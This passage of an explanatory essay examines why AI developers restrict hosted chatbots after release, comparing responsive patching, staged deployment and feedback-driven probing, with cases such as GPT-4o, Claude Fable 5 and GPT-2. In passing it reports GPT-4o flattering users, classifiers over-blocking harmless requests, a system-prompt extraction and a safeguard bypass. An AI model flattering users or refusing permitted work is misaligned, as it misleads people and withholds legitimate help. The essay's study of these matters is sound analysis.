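# Why AI developers restrict model behaviour after release: responsive patching versus planned staged deployment

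## How a released chatbot is restricted, and three accounts of why

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on computers that their developers control. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (a way for other software to send it requests), and never get a copy of it. The developer can therefore keep changing the product after release, and many of these changes restrict what the chatbot will answer, what it can do or who can use it.

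Users find it hard to interpret a restriction because a refusal looks the same whatever the reason for it. When a chatbot explains something one week and refuses the same question the next, the company may have rushed to fix an embarrassing failure. It may instead have followed a schedule written months earlier, or deliberately left the limit undecided until it saw how people used the chatbot.

These restrictions all depend on the company hosting the model rather than releasing it for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and notes that a developer who hosts a model can revoke access to it, while people who download one can remove its safety controls. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes how developers should respond to dangerous behaviour after release, excludes downloadable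 models for that reason.

### The means of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available tools by what they limit: who may use the model, how often, which capabilities, for which purposes, and whether the model runs at all. How fast a company can apply a tool and what trace the tool leaves are more useful for working out why the company acted.

The quickest way to restrict a released chatbot is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. This requires no training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. The company completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the system prompt late that night, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

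It is hard to predict how strongly such an edit will act. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that a fixed instruction to generate safe responses made small open models only marginally less toxic. An edit to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a larger effect than expected. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company removed the line on 20 April, according to its account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

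A prompt edit can leave almost no public trace. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its Claude apps, but its *System prompts* page carries only one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version used in some chats with web search turned off. The page does not show instructions that appear only in other versions. In the GPT-4o case, outsiders depended on a leak. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared the two texts. Text extracted this way is weaker evidence than a company record, but here it had some support because an OpenAI employee, quoted by Willison, had said publicly that the original system message had unintended effects.

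A usage cap should be about as quick, since the company only has to change a number. It can limit prompts per hour, the total number of users or the number of applications that run on the model, and it can force a conversation to restart after a set number of exchanges. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these limits can also trigger automatically, which suits failures that spread faster than people can meet to discuss them. Users notice caps easily because they run into them. When Anthropic restored its Claude Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it told subscribers that they could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it through 7 July and would need to buy credits after that (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Users can also suspect a cap when there is none. Claude Code customers complained in the spring of 2026 that their allowances were draining faster than expected,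 and Anthropic attributed this to a bug that made the software process the same material repeatedly.

Safety classifiers take longer to update, though how much longer depends on what the company builds. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that flags or blocks risky-looking requests and answers. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe the system they built at Cisco, the networking company, to defend language models against attack. When analysts there find a new attack, they first write a rule that matches its characteristic wording, test the rule on ordinary prompts and release it immediately. Cisco retrains the classifier later and has to roll it out gradually, because the new version may block inputs that the old one allowed. Some of the new refusals that puzzle the user from one week to the next are therefore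 unintended side effects.

Anthropic took a little over two weeks in June 2026 to train a classifier against one way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before. Rewriting the same model's biology classifier took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff redrafted the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained and tested the classifier. These changes loosened the restrictions, but a tightening of similar scope would have to go through the same stages.

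When a classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or, more gently, fall back to an older or weaker model. In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred, and estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The article also notes that developers who used the API without switching the fallback on got a refusal instead. The two percentages are compatible because the first covers sessions of ordinary use and the second covers tasks in a demanding test.

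A company can also hide the intervention from users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and put the share of affected traffic at roughly 0.03%. Without that disclosure, users would have had little evidence that answers were being deliberately weakened. After protests, Anthropic agreed to make the limit visible.

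A rollback replaces the released version of a model with an earlier one. It can be faster than adding a new classifier if the older version is still available. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on the Monday after its prompt edit and took around 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A rollback removes the whole update, including any useful changes. The withdrawn GPT-4o update had also included attempts to improve the model's use of memory and make its data more current. Users notice the model's old manner returning, but they may have no record of what the update changed. OpenAI had not proactively announced this one and later conceded that its release notes contained too little detail.

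Retraining restricts a chatbot most deeply because it puts the limit in the model itself, where a change of system prompt does not simply delete it. Retraining also leaves behind whatever the company writes in its release notes. OpenAI says its engineers start from an existing base model, train it on examples of ideal responses and then score its answers with a set of reward signals, so that higher-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. The candidate then goes through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety checks and an A/B test, in which the company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the users do. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. Arif and colleagues say major versions usually appear once or twice a year. As a stopgap, they propose placing a short string of learned numbers before every input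 to steer an unchanged model towards the behaviour of a safer one. In one of their test models, this string added 0.003% to the number of parameters.

Withdrawing a feature or the whole model does not fit this order, since it is the most drastic step but can also be among the fastest. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica in three days. O'Brien and colleagues, who give these figures, caution that few customers had yet built anything on either system. The more businesses rely on a model, the more a shutdown costs them and the developer, and the more reluctant the developer may be to order one. A withdrawal is easy to notice, but noticing it does not reveal why the developer made it.

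### Three accounts, and orders from outside

Responsive patching means restricting a behaviour after release because an unexpected failure, complaint or scandal exposed it. The company thought the product was ready and learned otherwise. A restriction counts as responsive patching only if the problem surprised the company. A quick response alone does not show this, because the company may have prepared the restriction in advance.

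Planned staged deployment means releasing a model in steps, with the steps, the limits and the conditions for moving to the next step all set before release. Solaiman describes it as release in stages over a predetermined period, with the time between stages used for monitoring and research, and cites OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Such a plan depends on the company keeping control of the model. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), but the weights leaked after 12 days.

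Staged plans mostly widen access over time, but they can also schedule restrictions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told subscribers that their subscriptions would include the model through 22 June, and that it would remove the model from them on 23 June until it had the computing capacity to restore it. A subscriber who missed the announcement could easily have mistaken the removal for a change of plan.

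Feedback-driven probing means deliberately releasing a model with loose limits to learn from users which limits the product needs. It is closely related to iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive systems and using what it learns from each to make the next safer. Probing looks like responsive patching from outside, because in both the restriction follows something that users did. The difference is whether the company knowingly left the gap open at launch and was watching how people used it. Collecting feedback after starting with strict limits is not probing in this sense. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company knew Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first and was already working to improve the safeguards after launch.

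The accounts also differ in what a company's files from before the launch ought to contain, which makes them open to test.

An outside order is a separate cause. A government, regulator or court can impose or demand a restriction regardless of what the company intended, and the order can override a schedule, an experiment or a repair already under way. The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release, which voided the subscription timetable set on launch day. An order may still leave the company some choice in how to comply. This one required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and the company suspended it for everybody because, it said, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

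Other motives can produce the same appearance, and the most ordinary is cost. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen and used up customers' allowances. Two unrelated changes followed by mid-April: a faulty attempt to make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, and the word limit described above. The three changes affected different shares of the traffic at different times, and together they looked to users like one broad decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Accounts differ on how open the company was. Goldman wrote that it had rolled out changes quietly, while Anthropic maintains that a message inside the product explained the lower default. Both may be right, because there were three changes and Anthropic claims such a notice for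 only one of them.

O'Brien and colleagues list legal risk among the things that discourage a company from restricting a model, but the prospect of lawsuits from people harmed by a chatbot would encourage restriction. Politics also plays a part. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) presented the return of Fable 5 as a fragile truce between the company and the Trump administration, whereas Anthropic called it a "constructive resolution". A safety measure may also protect a business. Fable 5's launch safeguards covered distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, among other things. Anthropic argued that copies of its model's abilities could circulate without safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but the copies would also compete with Claude. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy,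 told his followers that the hidden limit on AI research strengthened the case that safety talk serves monopoly.

### Planning to fix things, and planning a particular limit

Companies that restrict a chatbot after a public failure tend to say they always expected to make corrections. Critics reply that the company plainly did not foresee the failure. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "plan" can mean preparing for failures in general or anticipating a specific one. A town with a fire brigade, for example, has prepared for fires without anticipating a particular fire.

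O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for cases in which the checks before release fall short, with a team on call, rules about who decides, and fallback arrangements for customers. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour. Users build autonomous agents that had been impractical under the old limit, and journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit, following a playbook it had already written for cases where users stretch a model's abilities in dangerous ways. Although the company had planned how to respond, it had not foreseen the campaign when it raised the limit, and it had to reverse its own decision.

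The restrictions on Fable 5 divide in the same way. Anthropic said on launch day that most biology requests would fall back to the older model for the time being, and that it hoped to narrow this block as soon as possible. It had therefore stated the subject, the limit and the intended direction of change in advance. The launch announcement was more general about cybersecurity. In it, Anthropic said that some ways around the safeguards were probably unavoidable and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Three days later the government acted on a report that researchers at Amazon had found one, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block it. Anthropic had expected bypasses in general, but its announcement did not specify this bypass or the additional block.

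A conditional plan falls between a general promise and a named limit. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance which findings will trigger which restrictions. If a company writes down such a rule before release, the restriction counts as planned even if nobody knew whether the trigger would occur. A promise to respond quickly to whatever turns up is much weaker. A week after the flattering update, OpenAI wrote, "We can't predict every issue," and said it would keep moving quickly to fix problems. That statement is consistent with any restriction, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI intended a particular one, and OpenAI published it after the failure.

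General readiness does explain how fast a company can act once it has decided to. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because it had a previous version to return to. Without one, it would have been just as surprised that Sunday, but it would have needed another round of training to fix the model.

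## What evidence could tell the accounts apart

Outsiders can learn little from how quickly a company restricted its model, so they do better to combine what the company wrote before release, what it did afterwards and how the people involved explain it. Responsive patching, planned staged deployment, feedback-driven probing and an order from outside the company should each leave different evidence.

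| Account | Documents | Behaviour | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive patching | Nothing from before launch names the limit or a trigger for it | The restriction follows publicity within days; it is often broader than the problem, and the company narrows it once it has a better fix | Staff recall surprise |
| Planned staged deployment | A record from before launch names the limit, and the date or condition for changing it | The change follows the date or condition, with or without publicity; its breadth matches the plan, and so does any later loosening or tightening | Staff recall a schedule |
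| Feedback-driven probing | A record from before launch acknowledges the gap, leaves the limit open and arranges for staff to study users' reports | The restriction follows a build-up of reports; it is fairly narrow, and later adjustments go both ways | Staff recall a wish to learn |
| Outside order | The order itself, with its date and terms | The change follows the order, covers at least what the order covers and may end with it | Officials and the company both mention the order |

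If a company wrote an instruction before launch to switch off image uploads once more than one in a thousand exposed a private document, that would be hard to explain without a plan. A general promise to fix problems fits every account. A staged plan should also leave records of the work done between stages. Solaiman notes that serious research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If a company moves to the next stage after three days, it may be staging the release to protect its servers rather than to study risks.

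The delay before a restriction is hard to measure because it starts when the company learned of the problem, which may be well before a newspaper reported it. The breadth of a restriction can also mislead. A surprised company tends to block too much because it does not yet know how far the problem extends, but a cautious company may do the same by design, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's block on biology.

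### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A document written before launch is valuable evidence because nobody could have written it to explain a scandal that had not happened yet. But the documents that become public are a biased selection, since companies publish those that make them look careful, and leakers and plaintiffs' lawyers look for those that make the companies look reckless. A large company also produces contradictory documents. One engineer's warning shows only that one engineer foresaw the problem. Further evidence is needed to show that the people who approved the release had read the warning and accepted the risk.

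A lack of documents needs even more careful interpretation. If investigators with access to a company's internal files find no mention of a limit, that is good evidence that nobody planned it. A journalist who finds nothing on the company's website has much weaker evidence, because companies never publish most of their plans.

Behaviour is harder to fake, and outsiders can often observe it, but the same behaviour fits several motives. Researchers who asked ChatGPT the same questions at intervals during its first year could show that its answers had changed, but not why OpenAI had changed them. A change made to cut costs can also look like a safety measure. A customer who noticed only the weaker answers after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning could easily have suspected one.

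Testimony is the only direct evidence of motive, and it usually comes from people with a stake in the answer. Companies that make statements during a controversy, as Microsoft did about Bing Chat in February 2023, also need to reassure customers and investors. A former employee may have a grudge or own shares in the company. People recalling events years later know how things turned out, and may sincerely remember a vague worry as a prediction.

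A developer's general statements of philosophy are weak evidence of why it imposed a particular restriction. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Although he held this view by 2025, the remark does not show that OpenAI left any particular gap open on purpose.

Sworn statements are stronger evidence than unsworn ones because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can question the witness using the company's own emails. But witnesses can still misremember, so a sworn account given five years later may be less reliable than an unsworn message from launch week.

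Statements against interest carry more weight because people seldom invent things that hurt them. American federal courts normally exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but for this reason they may admit one if the speaker is unavailable and the statement is so damaging that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

Whether an admission is damaging depends on the audience. A company that admits surprise looks careless to its customers, but in a lawsuit surprise may be the safer answer, since the plaintiff often wants to prove that the company knew of the danger. Saying that it released a model loosely in order to learn from the public sounds responsible at a conference but could be very damaging in a deposition. An executive's admission under oath to having left a known gap open is therefore much better evidence of probing than the same admission on a podcast.

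The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. A scheduled restriction that takes effect on time rarely makes news, whereas a public failure brings press coverage, leaks and sometimes a long explanation from the company. Suppose a company makes 100 restrictions, 20 in response to surprises and 80 on schedule (these numbers are invented). If the public hears about half of the surprises and one in twenty of the scheduled changes, it knows of ten surprises and four scheduled changes. Surprises then make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases. Famous examples can therefore show that responsive patching happens, but they are a poor guide to how often.

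### Why a company may sell first and fix later

A company can also have commercial reasons to release a product it knows is faulty. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modelled this choice for ordinary software in *Sell First, Fix Later*. In their model, a firm chooses whether to release early with many bugs or later with fewer, and how much to invest in fixing the product after release.

According to *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods would at comparable costs, and invests more in supporting it afterwards. This result depends on the cost of a patch, which engineers write once and can send to each additional customer for almost nothing. A hypothetical $1 million repair comes to $100 per customer if the firm has 10,000 customers, and to one cent if it has 100 million. Releasing early and repairing later therefore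 becomes more attractive as a software firm's market grows. A carmaker with a faulty brake has to repair every car it sold, so a larger market brings no comparable saving.

In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be socially optimal. This is presumably because the seller cannot charge customers for all they gain from having the product sooner, so it has too little reason to release early. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a second firm and found that the firm offering customers greater value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts out with more bugs, but the firm makes up for this by entering early and investing more in patches.

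Chatbots differ from the software in this model because the company hosts them. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends this line of research to hosted software. In its model, a vendor that hosts its software does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, and by fixing a smaller proportion of those defects. This is true even though the hosting vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects, which ought to make it more careful. The hosting vendor also makes a larger profit.

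*Sell First, Fix Later* models a trade-off between a firm and its customers and leaves out harm to third parties. A customer can weigh a spreadsheet program's bugs against its price, but people defamed by a chatbot, or cheated by a fraudster using one, never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the early release. If such harms are large, the paper's finding that firms release too late no longer follows. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models the adoption of a technology whose risks society discovers over time. In that model, the best path is gradual adoption, and the market departs from that path when firms do not bear all the damage they cause.

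These models explain why a company might rationally ship a chatbot with faults, perhaps just to be early to market. Proof that a company knew of a fault before launch therefore doesn't establish that it planned the later restriction or was experimenting on its users, though critics often draw one of those conclusions. A company that knew of a specific fault, scheduled no limit and had no interest in learning from users fits none of the three accounts. To establish a plan or an experiment, an internal list of known problems has to be accompanied by evidence of what the company meant to do about them.

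### Releasing in order to learn

Software firms were using customers to find faults long before chatbots existed. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) describes the programs that send crash reports to the manufacturer. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million of these reports a day. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, told customers in 2002 that such reports had let the company address 29% of Windows XP errors in one update. The firm's own testers could not have reproduced many of the errors, because the cause was the customer's particular combination of machine and software.

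August and Niculescu model this. The rate at which bugs are found depends on how many remain and how hard people are looking. Only the firm looks before release, but afterwards this rate grows with the number of users who send reports. In an invented example, if the testers find 2% of the remaining bugs each day and each reporting user finds 0.0001%, users find bugs faster than the testers once more than 20,000 of them send reports.

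The firm also loses goodwill for each remaining bug, and the loss grows with the number of users who might meet it, so the firm gains by finding errors while it still has few users. The model also implies that, in some cases, the firm does better to release later when customers report more errors, which advocates of early release might not expect.

A program can detect its own crash and report it automatically, but a chatbot that explains something dangerous has not crashed, and the user may be delighted with the answer. A company that releases a chatbot to learn where the limits belong therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a problem, and it needs people to read the conversations or complaints. That preparation should leave job assignments, categories and budgets in the company's files. If they are missing, a later claim that the release was meant to find those limits looks weaker.

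Whether it makes sense to learn by releasing also depends on whether the company can take the product back and whether it could have learned the same thing in the laboratory. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines both in a two-period model. A planner who cares about society as a whole chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b, but if AI is harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ.

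If harm exists, the chance of seeing it in the first period equals x, the scale of adoption. Seeing no harm in that period therefore lowers the probability that harm exists from μ to μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ], with a larger drop after a wider release. If the planner starts at 40%, adopts at half scale and sees no harm, the probability drops to 25%.

Now suppose that the planner can withdraw the technology. Full adoption in the first period then shows for certain whether it is harmful, and the planner continues only if it is safe. Adoption pays if

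b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0,

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the second period. The terms b − μd are the expected result of the first period, and the rest is the benefit of carrying on if the technology proves safe. Take b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9. Without any prospect of learning, the planner should stay out whenever the probability of harm exceeds 33%. With it, the experiment is worth running up to about 49%. (When Gans rearranges the condition in the January 2024 version, a plus sign turns into a minus, which would make the threshold far too high.)

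The conclusion changes if the planner cannot reverse the decision. An optimistic planner should then hold back, because the first release cannot be undone if it turns out to be harmful. A pessimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt nothing, may still adopt a little to find out about the harm. If laboratory tests can uncover the harm without any adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning", then learning is no longer a reason to release. Gans traces the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to lab learning, because in their model society learns over time, however little it adopts.

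The release of a hosted chatbot is only partly reversible, because the company can switch it off but cannot recall the answers it has already given or a forged picture that is already circulating. Laboratory testing is more useful for some faults than for others. Experts can test whether a model explains how to make a toxin, but they will find it harder to predict how millions of lonely people will behave after months of conversation. Gans similarly argues that, for AI that interacts with human behaviour, laboratory tests may detect the direct effects but miss how people adapt. A company's claim that it was probing is therefore more plausible for faults that depend on how people respond, and a company that meant to probe should have written down why its own tests could not settle the matter.

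Gans's planner serves society, however, while a company also serves its owners. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) instead let the developer decide. The developer can first release a model to a limited number of users, then decide whether to release it fully. The chance of learning anything from this trial is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that guarantees a result, and α, which is below 1, reflects how efficiently the trial produces information. If α is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of κ users has an even chance of producing a result. Adding users beyond κ teaches the developer nothing more.

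The size of a release can help test a company's claim that it released a product in order to learn. If a hundred thousand users would have revealed the problem, the wish to learn cannot explain why the company offered the product to a hundred million. It may have had other reasons, such as revenue or fear of a competitor, or it may have believed that rare problems appear only at full scale.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society and do not fully account for harm to third parties. Such a developer may see no need for a trial, release the model widely and then be surprised by what happens. Such optimism would produce responsive patching without any bad faith. They propose that a regulator decide whether a model needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow general release. This would also give outsiders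 a dated record of the decision from a source other than the company.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a trial. They recall that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that firms would deliberately limit a release to learn about risks. But they describe Glasswing as keeping the number of users small before a wider release, so it resembles the first stage of a plan more than a release with loose limits.

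### A worked example

Weighing such evidence means asking how likely each observation would be under each account. In an invented case, a company withdraws a chatbot feature within two days of bad press, nobody can find an earlier document that mentions the restriction, and the company restores part of the feature within a week.

Before looking at any of this, an observer gives responsive patching a probability of 0.5, a plan 0.3 and probing 0.2. The observer then estimates how probable each observation is under each account, and multiplies down the columns:

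| | Patching | Plan | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Withdrawal within two days of bad press | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No earlier document names the limit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Partial restoration within a week | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.108 | 0.003 | 0.0336 |
| Share of the total | 75% | 2% | 23% |

The observer can now more or less rule out a plan. Patching stands at 75%, but most of its lead over probing comes from the observer's initial judgement that patching was two and a half times as likely. The three observations together favour patching over probing by only 0.216 to 0.168, or about 1.3 to 1. The quick withdrawal favours patching by 3 to 2 and the partial restoration favours probing by 3 to 2, so they cancel out, and the remaining difference comes from the missing document. An observer who started with equal probabilities for all three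 accounts would end at 55% for patching and 43% for probing.

Then someone finds a memo from before the launch with instructions for staff to set the limits according to users' complaints. Suppose such a memo has a probability of 0.1 under patching, 0.3 under a plan and 0.7 under probing. Multiplying again raises probing to about 67% and lowers patching to 31%. The memo favours probing over patching by 7 to 1, which outweighs the three observations together.

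The memo's weight as evidence depends on how rarely companies write such memos when the problem later takes them by surprise. If the company attached the same paragraph to every launch, the probability of finding it if the patching account is true might be 0.5 rather than 0.1. The probability of the probing account would then rise to only 30%, and patching would remain more likely at 69%. Comparing a revealing memo with those for the company's other products would therefore help show how much weight to give it.

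The multiplication also assumes that, if a given account is true, the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, but often they are not. A company with a spare version ready can both withdraw a feature and restore part of it quickly, so the second observation may add little to the first. The memo and the missing document also overlap, because a company that tells its staff to find the limits later is unlikely to have named them already. In the extreme case, several newspaper reports rely on the same anonymous employee, and the observer should count them as one piece of evidence.

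### The records that now exist

AI developers now customarily produce some of the documents an investigator would want, such as system cards. These usually describe the tests run before release and the safeguards in place at launch, often with reasons for those safeguards. Because system cards appear on or near launch day, they can show that a company had named a limit in advance. They are much less useful for restrictions added later, unless the company updates them.

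Release notes cover the later changes, but they tend to list what changed without explaining why. xAI publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, so outsiders can compare the wording of successive versions, but they can only guess at the motive for an edit. Companies give their fullest explanations in the long accounts they publish after a failure, but they choose when to write these and already know the outcome when they do.

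Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that has applied since January 2026, a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, within 30 days of any material change to it, publish the new text with a justification. But a company can restrict a chatbot without changing its framework, and the law then doesn't require it to explain why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a company's public claims on that subject somewhat more trustworthy than ordinary publicity.

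SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the report to the state, developers must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but they don't have to explain why they chose a particular restriction in response. The category is narrow. It covers such things as injuries from a loss of control over a model, and excludes most answers that are merely embarrassing. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

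Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, have to disclose more of their reasoning. They sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that may pose systemic risks, a signatory has to tell the EU's AI Office why it considers those risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement. Stating those conditions comes close to naming a trigger in advance. After a serious incident, the signatory has to report the chain of events, its response and an analysis of the causes. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

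An AI Office official could therefore compare what a company expected before launch with how it explained the restriction afterwards, at least for the most serious risks. Outsiders generally cannot, because the full reports go only to the regulator. The code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. If a company restricts its chatbot because of mocking press coverage, neither regime requires it to tell the public why.

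## GPT-2 in 2019 and the doctrine of iterative deployment

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, years before either of these regimes existed, but still explained each step of the release in public. It had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published the smallest in February and the largest in November. OpenAI's dated posts make GPT-2 the clearest documented case of a staged plan, although the company worked out more of the plan along the way than it later implied.

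### What OpenAI had decided, and when

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2 and the decision to hold most of it back. OpenAI said it did this because people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Researchers could download a much smaller version, but OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The full model was impressive for its time but erratic. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

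In its February announcement, OpenAI limited the release, explained why, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It named no later stages and did not say whether it would ever release the full model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

The term "staged release" first appears in an update that OpenAI added to the same page in May, when it published the second model size. In November OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan". Staff may well have had such a plan in February, but the earliest public record of it is from May.

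| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI had said publicly beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Nothing about this model |
| May | 355 million | That it would discuss its strategy again in six months |
| August | 774 million | That it was releasing the sizes gradually, with a fuller analysis due at six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | That it planned to release this size in a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse changed the plan |

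(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In its charter, published nearly a year before the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It had therefore foreseen withholding some work, but the charter does not mention GPT-2 or its model sizes.

The May update listed what OpenAI would consider when deciding on further releases, but set no thresholds. The considerations included how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might build and publish a similar model, what misuse had been discovered, and how much demand there was for good uses. OpenAI judged the second size safe enough partly because many other groups could already train something comparable.

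By August the plan was more definite. OpenAI said it intended to publish the largest model within a few months, unless its research partners' findings or malicious use of the newly released 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider. It released the largest model in November, in line with that plan.

### What the partners found

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest models privately with partners studying the risks. By August it was working with four research organisations. Cornell University examined whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect its text after further training on a specialised subject. OpenAI also published about 250,000 text samples for each model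 size and setting, so that people without access to the larger models could work on detection.

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, to imitate how a disinformation operation would work, so the 72% figure doesn't describe the model's raw output. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

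Middlebury's researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each.

Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. This gap has a large effect on the share of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 articles in a million are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds finds 9,500 of them, but it also flags 49,500 articles that people wrote, so about five in six of the articles it flags are false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be.

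OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest model. The company said in November that this rate was too low for the detector to work on its own. It published the detector for researchers, while acknowledging that the release would also help people evade detection.

### Why the largest model came out in November

OpenAI justified releasing the largest GPT-2 model mostly by arguing that it would make little difference. When Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the public already had the 774-million model, OpenAI saw little added risk in releasing the largest. It had also found no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It expected publication to help researchers build better detectors. Others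 had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

The comparison with the previous size was possible only because OpenAI had released the model in stages. But a developer that always compares the next step with the last one can approve a long series of small increases that add up to something it would have refused at the start, although this was a minor problem with only four sizes.

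It is unclear what would have stopped the release. OpenAI had said that findings from its partners might change its plan, but it went ahead despite Middlebury's propaganda experiment. OpenAI had never said how bad a finding would have to be to change the plan, so outsiders cannot tell how close this one came. OpenAI also did not make reliable detection a condition of release, since it published the model with a detector well short of the accuracy it had described in August.

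### Objections at the time

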